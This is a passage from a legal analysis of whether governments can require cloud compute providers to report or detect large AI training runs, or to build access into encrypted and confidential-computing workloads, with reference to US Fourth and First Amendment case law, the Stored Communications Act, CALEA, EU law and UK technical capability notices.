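A provider sometimes learns what a customer is training without trying to find out. For example, an engineer at the Lisbon company might describe the company's model while asking for help with a faulty chip. A duty to report would require the provider to pass on what it learned, whereas a duty to search would require it to examine customers who have told it nothing, in case some are training reportable models.

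The difference matters under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government and usually requires a warrant. The amendment doesn't restrict a company that looks through customers' files for its own reasons. But if the company looks because the government told it to, a court may treat it as part of the government.

### The child-abuse reporting law

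The closest US model is the law on child sexual abuse material. Under 18 U.S.C. 2258A, an online provider with "actual knowledge" of such material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that forwards the reports to police. Under a separate clause, providers do not have to monitor their users or "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for the material.

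Many providers search anyway. Google's reviewers look at suspicious images and videos, and its software gives each confirmed one a digital fingerprint called a hash value. The software then compares users' files with the stored fingerprints. Google sent NCMEC 547,875 reports in 2020, according to Judge Pan's opinion in *United States v. Johnson* (2026). Google searches voluntarily, and its legal duty to report begins only when it finds something.

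Lu reads the 2024 Commerce proposal the same way, because it required providers to report only the covered training runs they knew of and did not order anyone to scan for others. But Commerce defined knowledge to include more than actual knowledge, and it required providers to report on their detection tools in an annual form. A provider might well decide to build such tools rather than tell an agency that could fine it, every year, that it had none.

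Commerce could remove most of this pressure by requiring providers to report only what they actually know and stating that they have no duty to look, but it would probably receive few reports. Google searches for abuse images because they drive away users and damage its reputation. A cloud provider has no similar reason to look for large training runs, which are legal and profitable, and it could avoid filing reports by asking fewer questions.

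### How a provider becomes a government agent

A duty to look could lead to a Fourth Amendment violation in four steps:

1. The government requires the provider to look for training runs, or strongly encourages it to.
2. The provider examines customers' work mainly for that reason, so a court treats it as the government's agent.
3. The examination reveals something that the customer could reasonably expect to keep private, which makes it a search.
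4. Nobody obtained a warrant, and the government cannot show that the search was reasonable without one.

The appeals courts use different tests for the second step. Lu describes three, and all three would probably produce the same result for a provider that built a training classifier only because a rule required it.

| Appeals courts | What they ask | Provider with a compulsory classifier |
|---|---|---|
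| Fifth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Did the government know of the search and accept it, and did the company intend to help the government instead of itself? | Probably an agent |
| First Circuit | How far did the government prompt or control the search, and whose interests did the company mainly serve? | Probably an agent |
| Sixth and Eighth Circuits | Did the company perform a public function, act under compulsion or cooperate with the government? One is enough. | An agent, because of the compulsion |

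In *United States v. Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent when its software matched files in a man's email account to known abuse images. The law compelled Google to report what it found, but not to run the software. Courts have also been lenient about companies' motives. In a Seventh Circuit case, Facebook only had to state that it had an independent business purpose for monitoring its platform.

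The same reasoning would protect a provider that already classifies workloads to run its data centre more efficiently and then has to report what it learns. Providers could also point to their acceptable-use policies, which forbid illegal and harmful uses. Lu rightly thinks this argument would be much weaker for detailed monitoring that a provider began only after a law required it, because it is hard to claim a business purpose for a system the provider had never wanted.

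Government encouragement can be enough to make a private search government action, even when the law does not require the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court considered federal rules that required railways to test workers for alcohol and drugs in some cases and only allowed it in others. The Court treated even the optional tests as government action, because officials had removed the legal obstacles to testing and made clear that they favoured it and wanted access to the results. A provider could make a similar argument about Commerce's question on detection tools, although a question on a form is weaker encouragement than the railway rules.

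The Court upheld the railways' tests because it found that the interest in rail safety made them reasonable without a warrant. So a court that treated a provider as a government agent would still have to decide whether the monitoring was reasonable. Commerce would argue that it wanted the reports to prevent attacks on American networks, not to prosecute customers.

The organisation that receives the reports may also count as part of the government under the Fourth Amendment. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's filter matched one of four images attached to an email, and AOL sent the whole email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. NCMEC is legally a private nonprofit, but the Tenth Circuit held that it was a governmental entity, or at least a government agent, largely because of the duties and powers Congress had given it. The court also held that the analyst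 had gone beyond AOL's search, since nobody at AOL had opened the email. Seferis and Fist's proposed central body, which would collect details of smaller computing jobs from many providers, could be treated the same way. If a statute gave that body its main tasks, calling it an industry organisation would not keep it outside the Fourth Amendment.

### What officials may open after an automated flag

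The Fourth Amendment does not restrict a classifier that a provider runs for its own purposes, but it does restrict what officials do when the classifier flags something. Under the private-search doctrine, officials may repeat a search that a private party has already made, but they need a warrant or another exception to the warrant requirement to go further.

The leading case is *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express workers opened a damaged package, found bags of white powder and called a federal agent, who opened the package again. The Supreme Court held that the agent needed no warrant because there was a "virtual certainty" that he would find nothing else of significance. In *Walter v. United States* (1980), by contrast, people who received a misdirected shipment of films read the explicit labels but could not see what was on them. FBI agents watched the films with a projector,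 and the Court held that this went beyond the private search.

Appeals courts disagree about how to apply these cases when software has matched a file's hash value but nobody at the company has opened that user's copy.

| Appeals court | Case | May police open the matched file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | *Reddick* (2018) | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | *Miller* (2020) | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit | *Wilson* (2021) | No |
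| Second Circuit | *Maher* (2024) | No |
| Fourth Circuit | *Lowers* (March 2026) | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | *Brillhart* (July 2026) | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | *Johnson* (July 2026) | Not decided |

In *Wilson*, Google's software flagged four email attachments, and a federal agent opened them. The Ninth Circuit held that the agent learned much more than Google had told the government, because he saw what the images showed, while Google had supplied only a general category for each. The court also reasoned that Google's earlier viewing of another person's copy did not reduce Wilson's privacy in his own copy.

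The Fourth Circuit reached the same result in *United States v. Lowers* (2026). Google had matched 156 files in one account, and its reviewers had opened 31 of them. A detective then opened at least three of the others without a warrant. In her opinion, Judge Thacker compared a digital file to a sealed envelope, because nobody can know for certain what is inside without opening it. She also faulted the prosecutors for offering no evidence of how often Google's software makes mistakes, because the government has to prove that the technology is reliable.

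Four months later, Judge Newsom took the opposite view for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). He thought an officer who opened Brillhart's copy of the file would learn nothing important, because a Google reviewer had already examined and classified an identical one. *CA11* (2026), a case note on the ruling, quotes his explanation that the software saved one person the trouble of confirming what another had already concluded.

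The D.C. Circuit declined to break the tie in *Johnson*. Google's video tool flags slightly altered copies as well as exact ones, so nobody could tell whether Johnson's files were identical to anything a reviewer had seen. Judge Pan knew of no court that had accepted an inexact match as a private search. She assumed that the police needed a warrant and upheld the conviction on other grounds. In a Snapchat case, the Supreme Court has been asked to resolve the split. Mealey's *Wisconsin Opposes High Court Review In Snapchat CyberTip Search Dispute* (2026) reports that the state called the case a "poor vehicle" for doing so.

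A flag from a training classifier is much weaker evidence than any of these matches, because nobody has already examined an identical copy of the Lisbon company's model. The flag means only that the company's power use and other readings resemble those of known training jobs. If the provider ran the classifier on every rental, about three flags in four could be wrong. Even a correct flag would show only that the chips were training something, not what the data contained. That falls short of the "virtual certainty" that the Eleventh Circuit requires, so officials in any circuit would probably need a warrant to open the company's training data based on the flag. They could still read the provider's report without one, since it contains only what the provider had found.

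Lu suggests that a provider could have an employee confirm each flag, which would widen the private search that officials may repeat. But the employee would have to examine the customer's work more closely, which might breach the provider's contract. A provider that added this review to satisfy Commerce would also look more like a government agent.

Getting a warrant need not take long. The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees* cites a study of 33,000 warrant applications in Utah in which judges took a median of three minutes and approved 93 percent at the first attempt. Probable cause, meaning a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime, would be harder to show. A reliable match to child-abuse images does much to show it, because possessing them is a crime. Training a large model is not a crime, so officials would need some evidence of hacking or another offence,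 however accurate the classifier was.

The usual remedy for an illegal search is to exclude the evidence from a criminal trial, and even that often fails. Lowers and Johnson both remained convicted. Exclusion would matter little to an agency that only wanted to know who was training large models, so an opponent of the rule would do better to ask a court to block it before it took effect.

### Usage data after Chatrie

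Running a classifier is a search only if the customer has a protected privacy interest in the readings it analyses. The government would mainly rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

The doctrine comes from two cases about business records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), unrelated to the Google case of the same name, the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no protected interest in his cheques and deposit slips because he had voluntarily shown them to the bank. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Court applied the same rule to the numbers a man dialled, which the telephone company recorded for its own business.

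The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that the government conducted a search when it obtained seven days of records showing which phone masts Timothy Carpenter's mobile phone had connected to. The records revealed far more than cheques or dialled numbers did, and Carpenter had not really chosen to share them, because a phone creates them automatically and people can hardly live without one. The Court did not decide whether the government could obtain records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

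The Supreme Court answered that question on June 29, 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had a warrant that required Google to identify phones within 150 metres of the building. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within 20 metres. After three rounds of requests, police had three names and two hours of Okello Chatrie's movements. The government argued that two hours was too little to count as a search, and that Chatrie had chosen to switch the service on. The Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the data was a search.

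*Chatrie* changed the law in ways that matter for cloud records. The government can no longer defend access to protected data by saying it took only a little. Its argument that people give up their privacy by choosing an optional service is also weaker, since the Supreme Court pointed out that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires such a choice. The majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. That comparison helps a customer who keeps training data in the cloud.

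The dissenters warned of "seismic" consequences, according to CyberScoop (2026). But the majority distinguished the older cases without overruling them, so bank records and dialled numbers remain unprotected. The majority also relied heavily on how much can be learned about a person's private life from a phone. Nothing comparable can be learned about anyone in Lisbon from an invoice for 1,000 chips. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn noted in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that many lower courts had read *Carpenter* narrowly, and expected years of litigation over how *Chatrie* would apply to AI.

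| Information about the Lisbon company | Closest precedents | Protected? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details, chips and hours | *Miller* (1976), *Smith* | Probably not |
| IP addresses used to log in | Appeals court rulings that follow *Smith* | Probably not |
| Second-by-second chip readings | *Carpenter*, *Chatrie* | Unclear |
| Training data, code and model weights | *Chatrie*'s comparison with emails and documents | Probably |

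Lu had predicted a similar division between usage data and content before *Chatrie*. The chip readings are the hard case. Like phone-mast records, they accumulate automatically, and the customer does not hand them over in any ordinary sense. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), the Seventh Circuit held that a city utility searched people's homes by recording their electricity use every 15 minutes, because the readings could reveal what residents were doing. A classifier also infers activity from readings, and the chip readings are much finer. But homes get more protection than data centres, and the court found the city's search reasonable, partly because the utility wasn't looking for evidence of crimes.

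A rule that makes providers report every customer above a threshold also resembles the warrant in *Chatrie*. Police usually start with a suspect and ask for that person's records. With a reverse warrant, they start with criteria and ask a company which users match them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains. The Fifth Circuit has held that warrants for all phones in an area are unconstitutionally general, and the Supreme Court left that question open in *Chatrie*. A reporting rule would also pick out customers by criteria, but permanently and without a judge. If chip-hours are unprotected, however, the customer cannot object on this ground.

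A foreign customer may be unable to object. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by US agents, because he had no substantial voluntary connection to the United States. The Lisbon company has a stronger position because its data is on American machines under a contract with an American firm, but it could not be sure of winning. The provider has a better claim, because the usage records are its own.

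### When routine records are still protected

To help find illegal rentals, New York City passed a law in 2018 that required Airbnb and similar companies to file a monthly report on every short-term rental they arranged in the city. For each rental, the report would have listed the host's name and contact details, the property's address, the number of nights and the fees. Airbnb already had this information, so the reports were routine disclosure in almost every way.

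In *Airbnb v. City of New York* (2019), Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal district court in Manhattan blocked the law before it took effect. He found that the companies had their own Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they kept the records confidential to protect themselves from competitors and retain customers' trust. The third-party doctrine did not defeat that claim, since the companies were defending their own files. He thought the law was probably unreasonable because it demanded data on tens of thousands of listings every month, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts of breaking the law. The companies could produce the records easily, but that did not change the result. After a settlement in 2020, the city switched to quarterly reports and exempted some listings.

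The ruling is a serious problem for the idea that a government may demand whatever a company already records. Lu's distinction between existing records and new systems is about how much work a duty creates, but the court in *Airbnb* based its decision on how much information the government would take. A report that takes little work to produce can therefore still be an unreasonable search.

However, it was a preliminary ruling by one district judge, and there is a strong precedent on the other side. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a duty on banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. These were also routine reports of ordinary business records, required whether or not the bank suspected a crime. But the threshold excluded most customers, and Congress had found that reports of large cash transactions were useful in investigating crime.

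A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations looks more like the bank law. Few customers rent that much computing power, and the government is interested in these rentals because of their size. Commerce budgeted for about 500 notifications, far fewer than the number of Airbnb listings. Under the 2024 proposal, providers would also have kept most identity records themselves unless Commerce asked for them.

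Lowering the threshold to detect training runs split among several providers would make the reporting duty more like the Airbnb law. At a threshold of 10^21 operations, Commerce would receive something close to each provider's list of AI customers.

The provider also needs a chance to object. Los Angeles required hotels to record each guest's name, address, car and method of payment, and to show the register to any police officer who asked. A hotelier who refused could go to jail for six months. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection duty because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. The hotels did not challenge the duty to keep the register, and the Court left it in place.

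*Patel* would require only modest changes to a training-report rule. The proposal's follow-up questions would pose the greatest risk. A provider that thinks a question goes too far should be able to get a ruling without first breaking the law. Commerce could demand the further information by administrative subpoena, which an agency can issue without a judge's approval, and let the provider challenge the subpoena in court before any fine.

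The government can avoid this requirement in closely regulated industries, whose owners have little reason to expect privacy from inspectors. In *Patel*, the Court said it had recognised only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards. Lower courts have added to the list. SMU's *Petitions and applications docketed on March 23, 2026* (2026) reproduces a lobsterman's complaint that the First Circuit used the administrative-search doctrine to uphold a rule requiring GPS trackers on lobster boats. Cloud computing has no comparable history of licensing and inspection, so Commerce would struggle to use the exception now.

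### Limits on subpoenas and court orders

Officials can already use a subpoena or a court order to get records about one customer, and the law limits the burden these demands can place on a company. Under the federal rules for civil cases, a judge must quash a subpoena that imposes an "undue burden". In criminal cases, a judge may quash one if complying would be "unreasonable or oppressive".

Agencies' subpoenas get more deference. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), the D.C. Circuit explained that companies should expect some burden, and that courts generally step in only when compliance threatens to disrupt a company's normal operations. Copying the Lisbon company's invoice would fall far short of that standard. Halting thousands of machines to fit power probes might meet it, but a subpoena generally requires a company to hand over documents it already has, not to build a system to produce new ones.

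The Stored Communications Act (1986) adds rules for communications and cloud companies. It covers firms that offer the public computer storage or processing, which describes a compute provider well. The type of legal process depends on the information:

- A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, login times, IP addresses, length of service and means of payment.
- For most other usage records, officials need a court order under section 2703(d). They have to give specific facts showing that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.
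- For content, the usual practice since a Sixth Circuit ruling on email in 2010 is to get a warrant.

Pfefferkorn argues that the same law requires a warrant for people's conversations with AI models. A provider that receives a 2703(d) order can ask the judge to cancel or narrow it if the records are "unusually voluminous" or if compliance would cause an "undue burden". The government also generally has to pay the reasonable cost of finding and copying what it asks for.

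These limits fit Lu's concern better than the First Amendment does, because a provider can object to the work itself without showing that the work affects its speech. But they apply to individual demands and would not automatically apply to a standing duty to report. The 2024 proposal also did not offer to reimburse providers.

A more basic problem with that proposal is that section 2702 of the Act prohibits a provider from knowingly giving customer records to a government agency unless an exception applies. Congress wrote an exception for child-abuse reports to NCMEC but none for training reports. The Ninth Circuit held in *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011) that the wider law of which the Act is part protects foreign citizens too, so the Lisbon company could probably rely on the Act even if it had no Fourth Amendment rights. Commerce could argue that the emergency-powers law behind its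 rule overrides the ban, or require providers to obtain customers' consent in their contracts, but an exception passed by Congress would be much safer.

### Europe's ban on general monitoring

EU law distinguishes more directly between reporting and searching. Since 2000 it has barred member states from placing internet intermediaries under a general obligation to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to seek out signs of illegal activity. The rule is now Article 8 of the Digital Services Act, whose recitals list cloud computing among the hosting services it covers. Article 18 requires a hosting company to tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Like the US child-abuse law, it requires companies to report what they learn without requiring them to search.

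The EU's Court of Justice explained the reasons for the ban in *Scarlet Extended* (2011). SABAM, a Belgian organisation that collects royalties for musicians and other authors, wanted the internet provider Scarlet to block its customers from sharing music files illegally. The Court held that ordering Scarlet to filter all its customers' traffic would amount to general monitoring. The order would also infringe Scarlet's freedom to conduct its business, because the company would have to install a complicated, costly and permanent computer system at its own expense. The Court added that the filter would threaten customers' privacy and might block lawful material by mistake. In *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012), it applied the same reasoning to a social network that stored its users' files.

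A national law that made cloud providers run a training classifier would share most of these features, since it would be permanent, it would cover all customers, and the provider would pay for it. The government's best reply would be that the classifier reads power use and network traffic, not the information customers store, and so falls outside Article 8. That argument might avoid the ban, but a court would still have to weigh the cost to the provider's business. *Scarlet Extended* supports Lu's view that engineering costs can make a duty excessive far more clearly than any US free-speech case does, though it rests on a right to conduct a business that the First Amendment does not contain.

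The European ban leaves room for narrower duties. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order Facebook to find and remove copies of a post already ruled defamatory, including versions with essentially the same meaning, provided that Facebook did not have to make its own assessment of the content. A duty to report rentals above a fixed number of chip-hours would meet a similar condition, but a duty to decide which customers' models could help hackers would fail it because the provider would have to make its own assessment.

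## Encrypted workloads and orders to build access

If the Lisbon company encrypts its work and keeps the keys, its provider can't read the content. A government that wanted the content would have to order the provider to build a way in, often called a backdoor. Judges and legislators have argued for decades about how much of this work they may demand of a company, mostly in disputes over telephones.

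### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Data at rest sits on a disk, data in transit moves across a network, and data in use is in a chip's memory while the chip works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine. Lu notes that Google encrypts all stored customer content by default, and that Amazon's main storage service has encrypted new files automatically since January 2023.

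Default encryption protects customers' data if someone steals a disk, but the provider can still read the data if it holds the keys. Customers of Amazon, Microsoft and Google can prevent this by keeping their own keys.

Customer-held keys don't protect data while it is being processed. Training a model on ordinary chips requires unencrypted data. Cryptographers have found ways to compute on encrypted data, but these are far too slow for training large models. The customer therefore has to decrypt the data on the provider's machines, where an administrator might be able to copy it from memory.

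Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. Server processors from Intel and AMD can encrypt a customer's memory with a key that the processor generates and never releases. The provider's hypervisor, the software that divides a server among customers, can start and stop the customer's virtual machine but can read its memory only in encrypted form. Amazon relies on a design that gives its staff no direct access to the machine. According to Lu, they can maintain it only through a small set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

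AI chips gained similar protection later. On Nvidia's H100, the customer's software first verifies that the chip is genuine, and the processor and chip then encrypt everything that passes between them. The H100 blocks outside access to its memory but doesn't encrypt it. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the links between AI chips, which matters because developers spread a large model over many chips.

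Chip makers generally don't promise that this protection will stop someone who can tamper with the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to intercept traffic between processor and memory and extract secrets from Intel and AMD servers. A cloud provider has physical access to every server it owns, so it could in theory attack its own customers this way, one machine at a time.

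### One protected training job

Suppose the Lisbon company uses all of these protections for its month of training:

1. It encrypts its chemical data in Lisbon and uploads the encrypted files to the provider's disks.
2. It starts protected virtual machines connected to the 1,000 chips. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed statement of which chips and software are running.
3. The company checks the attestation and, if it matches what the company expected, sends the decryption key into the protected memory.
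4. Software inside the protected memory decrypts the data and sends it to the AI chips over an encrypted connection.
5. Every few hours, the software saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the half-trained model, and encrypts it before writing it to disk.

The provider still learns a good deal.

| Information | Can the provider observe it? |
|---|---|
| Chips rented, hours and payments | Yes |
| Power use of each server | Yes |
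| Amount and timing of traffic between machines | Yes |
| Size and timing of stored files | Yes |
| Detailed activity counters inside the AI chips | Mostly not, because Nvidia disables them in confidential mode |
| Training data, code and model weights | No |

The provider can therefore still calculate that the rental involved at most 2.6 × 10^24 operations, and reporting this is no harder than for an unprotected job.

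The provider can also get some evidence of a model's size from file sizes, because encryption barely changes the length of a file. Developers often store each weight in two bytes, but a full checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per weight because it includes the optimiser's running records. A 140-gigabyte file could therefore hold the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model or a full checkpoint of a 10-billion-parameter one. The company could defeat this estimate by padding its files. Model size was one of the criteria in the 2024 proposal, but file sizes give no evidence of what the model can do.

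### What the provider would have to change

The provider could read the stored files if it required a copy of every customer's encryption key. It would then have to protect those copies, and no customer could keep sole control of its data.

Reading data in use is harder. The provider would have to place monitoring software inside the protected memory or weaken the hardware's protection. Either change should show up in the attestation, and the Lisbon company would then refuse to send its key. The provider could hide the change only with a false attestation, which for most of these systems would require help from Intel, AMD or Nvidia, whose keys make attestations trustworthy. Amazon signs attestations for some of its own systems, so it could do more of this alone.

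The simplest option would be to stop offering confidential computing, which would remove the protection from every customer who uses it.

A hidden change could also affect every customer. Providers run the same designs on thousands of machines, so a weakened version that the chip maker had approved might work on all of them. Criminals or foreign intelligence services would want to steal it. Engineers could try to lock it to one machine, but other customers would still know that a valid attestation might be false, and they would have no way to check their own.

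An order to build access would also come too late if officials became suspicious of the Lisbon company only after its rental ended. By then, the provider would have cleared the chips' memory, and the company would still hold the key to the stored files. A government that wanted reliable access would need providers to build it in advance for customers nobody yet suspects.

### Court orders in a single investigation

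The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate" to support their work. Prosecutors use it to make companies help carry out warrants.

The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and wanted to attach pen registers, devices that record the numbers dialled, to two telephone lines. A judge ordered the telephone company to help, but it refused to lease the FBI the spare lines it needed to install them discreetly. The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to four. It said that courts may not impose "unreasonable burdens" on third parties, but found this burden reasonable for several reasons. The suspects were using the company's own lines, and the FBI had no other way to install the devices. The work took little effort, and the company would be paid at its usual rates. The company also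 used pen registers itself to check bills and detect fraud.

The last reason is close to Lu's distinction between existing records and new systems. The provider already keeps the Lisbon company's usage records for billing, so copying them would resemble the telephone company's help. Building access to protected memory would be different, because the provider has no tool for this and sells a product designed to make such a tool impossible.

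The Ninth Circuit measured burden differently in *Company v. United States* (2003), which it decided under the Wiretap Act, not the All Writs Act. The FBI wanted to listen to conversations in a car through its built-in system for emergencies and roadside help. While agents were listening, the customer could not use the service normally, even in an emergency. The Wiretap Act requires companies to assist with "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. The court held, two to one, that disabling the service entirely violated this requirement, but it did not decide how much interference the Act allows.

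A cloud provider could argue that confidentiality is the service it sells, so secretly reading a customer's memory would disable that service. The government would reply that the training job would run exactly as before. The provider's argument seems stronger when the customer has paid extra for confidential computing, but the Ninth Circuit was concerned with a driver who might need an ambulance, and losing access to that help is more serious than losing confidentiality.

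The largest dispute over building access began in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino. The FBI couldn't safely guess the passcode, because the phone might erase its data after ten wrong attempts. The judge told Apple to write software that would remove this feature, eliminate the delays between guesses and let the FBI enter guesses electronically. Apple could design the software to run only on that phone.

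Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple privacy manager, estimated in a sworn statement that six to ten employees would have to spend much of their time on the work for two to four weeks. That is at most 12 to 40 person-weeks. The Justice Department replied that the work might need only six of Apple's 100,000 employees.

The government had the better argument on labour alone. Apple's more persuasive point was that it would have to guard the software, or destroy it and rebuild it for the next case. Many more cases would have followed, since the Manhattan district attorney alone said he had 175 locked iPhones. Apple also argued that the order would force it to weaken its own product. The FBI then found another way into the phone, and the case ended without a ruling on any of these arguments.

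Magistrate Judge James Orenstein refused a similar request in a Brooklyn drug case that month. He held that the All Writs Act does not allow courts to give the government powers that Congress has considered and chosen not to grant. He also found the burden on Apple unreasonable, even though the company had helped unlock phones in at least 70 earlier cases. He reasoned that the telephone company used pen registers in its ordinary business, whereas Apple would not normally bypass a security feature that it advertised to customers.

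Orenstein's ruling supports Lu better than any of the compelled-speech cases, because he treated making a company work against its own business as a burden in itself. But no other court has to follow a magistrate judge's decision. The ruling also concerned an order to help with one warrant, and Congress could still pass a law requiring every provider to build access, as it did for telephone companies.

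### The wiretap-capability law

In 1994, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) because new digital telephone systems were making wiretaps harder. The act requires telecommunications carriers to design their networks so that they can carry out court-approved wiretaps, but it bars officials from dictating the design.

CALEA contains the most detailed US test of when building access is too burdensome. A carrier can ask the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide whether a change is "reasonably achievable". The FCC first considers whether it would cause significant difficulty or expense for the carrier or its users. It then weighs a list of factors, including:

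- public safety and national security
- the privacy and security of communications that nobody has permission to intercept
- the effect on the cost and operation of the carrier's equipment
- the carrier's financial resources
- competition and the development of new technology

If the FCC finds that the change is not reasonably achievable, the Attorney General may agree to pay the extra cost. If the Attorney General does not agree to pay, the law treats the carrier as having complied. Congress authorised $500 million for the programme, mainly to pay for changes to equipment that carriers had installed by the start of 1995.

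This test would suit an order to open confidential computing much better than the First Amendment's test of undue burden, because the FCC would directly consider engineering costs and the risk to other customers. It could also distinguish between Amazon and a reseller with 20 employees.

However, CALEA does not apply to the Lisbon company's rental because the law excludes "information services", which include storing, processing and retrieving data. The FCC extended the law to broadband and some internet telephone companies in 2005, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the extension in 2006, but renting out chips to train a model is still data processing.

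Even if CALEA did cover cloud computing, the provider would not have to decrypt the company's workload. A carrier has to decrypt a customer's communications only if it supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them. The provider might meet the first condition, because it sells confidential computing as a feature, but it doesn't have the key. If the company relied on default encryption instead, the provider would hold the key and would have to use it.

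CALEA's limits apply only to the duties it creates, so Congress could impose heavier duties on cloud providers in another law. A provider would need a constitutional argument to defeat such a law.

### Whether a backdoor is compelled speech

Lu argues that an order to write decryption software would itself be compelled speech. A court would then apply strict scrutiny instead of the Zauderer test, and she thinks an order to build a general backdoor would fail it.

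Her argument starts with the idea that computer code can be speech. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so the ruling isn't binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit reached a similar conclusion in a case brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website.

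Lu then argues that a cloud provider's encryption expresses its views on privacy, which it also states publicly. A government order to write a backdoor would make the provider convey a message it rejects and contradict its promises to customers. She compares this to *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), in which the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not make a driver display the state motto, "Live Free or Die", on his number plate. She concludes that the order would be a content-based law, subject to strict scrutiny, because it would favour the government's view of privacy over the provider's.

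National security is a compelling interest, but the law would also have to be narrowly tailored. Lu thinks a backdoor into every account would be far too broad, because only a small fraction of the data would relate to dangerous models. It also might not work, because a developer with something to hide could add its own encryption or divide the training among several places. She accepts that an order to unlock one phone in a criminal investigation is much narrower.

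The main objection is that some code performs a function without expressing anything. Lu cites the legal scholars Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt for the view that compelled backdoors raise no First Amendment problem when the encryption software is purely functional. Courts have also distinguished between expressive and functional code. On this view, an order to write a backdoor is like an order to fit a lock that the fire brigade can open, because neither forces anyone to say anything.

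Lu replies that a cloud provider's encryption is both functional and expressive. It carries out the provider's policy on privacy, and code doesn't lose its constitutional protection just because it also does something useful.

That reply is only partly convincing. It may show that the provider's existing encryption is expressive, but the government would be ordering new code for a backdoor, which few people outside the company would ever read. The driver in *Wooley*, by contrast, had to show a slogan to everyone on the road. The government also wouldn't care what ideas the code expressed as long as it worked. Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code that the government was restricting, and neither case was about making someone write code.

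*Junger* is also weaker support for Lu's argument for strict scrutiny. The Sixth Circuit said courts should consider what encryption code does and described intermediate scrutiny as the relevant test. The Second Circuit took the same approach in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against publishing a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs. It accepted that the program was speech but held that the order targeted its function. A judge who followed these cases would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a backdoor order, if any First Amendment test applied. An order for a general backdoor could still fail, because intermediate scrutiny forbids burdening much more speech than necessary.

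Lu's argument is stronger for confidential computing than for phones, because confidential computing depends on attestations. A hidden backdoor would work only if someone signed a false statement telling the customer that the machine was running the expected software. The customer relies on that statement when deciding whether to send a key, so forcing a company to sign it looks much more like compelled speech than forcing it to write code does. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made a similar argument in the 2016 Apple case, because iPhones run only software that carries Apple's digital signature.

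This version of Lu's argument is strongest against secret access and much weaker against a public ban on encryption that the provider can't open. The government could require a provider to disable the protection openly, so that the attestation showed the change or no longer existed. Nobody would then have to sign anything false. The provider would have to stop advertising that it couldn't read customers' data, but only because the claim was no longer true.

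### The UK's technical capability notices

In the United Kingdom, ministers can already order companies to build access. Section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 allows the Home Secretary to give a company a technical capability notice. Keenan and Basri (2026), in *The Ticker Tape*, explain that a notice obliges the company to develop and maintain the ability to help when officials later obtain a warrant, but doesn't authorise surveillance by itself. The required ability can include removing encryption that the company applied.

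Before giving a notice, the Home Secretary must consult the company and consider the likely benefits, the number of users, technical feasibility, cost and other effects on the company. A senior judge, called a Judicial Commissioner, must approve the notice.

| Question | CALEA | UK technical capability notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to build access? | All telecommunications carriers the law covers | Companies that the Home Secretary chooses, potentially including cloud providers |
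| When must they remove encryption? | If they supplied it and have the means to decrypt | If they applied it, or someone applied it for them, and the notice requires it |
| Who decides whether the work is too burdensome? | The FCC | The Home Secretary, with a review process and an appeal to a tribunal |
| Who pays? | The government may pay for some changes | The government contributes to the cost |
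| Is the duty public? | Yes | No, unless the Home Secretary gives permission |

In the Lisbon job, the files that the company encrypted before uploading them are probably outside a UK notice, because the provider didn't apply that encryption. It is less clear whether a notice would cover confidential computing. The customer turns it on and the processor creates the key, but the provider supplies the service, so the Home Secretary could argue that the provider applied the protection. CALEA would excuse a provider that had no key, but a UK notice could require the provider to redesign the service so that it had one, if that were feasible.

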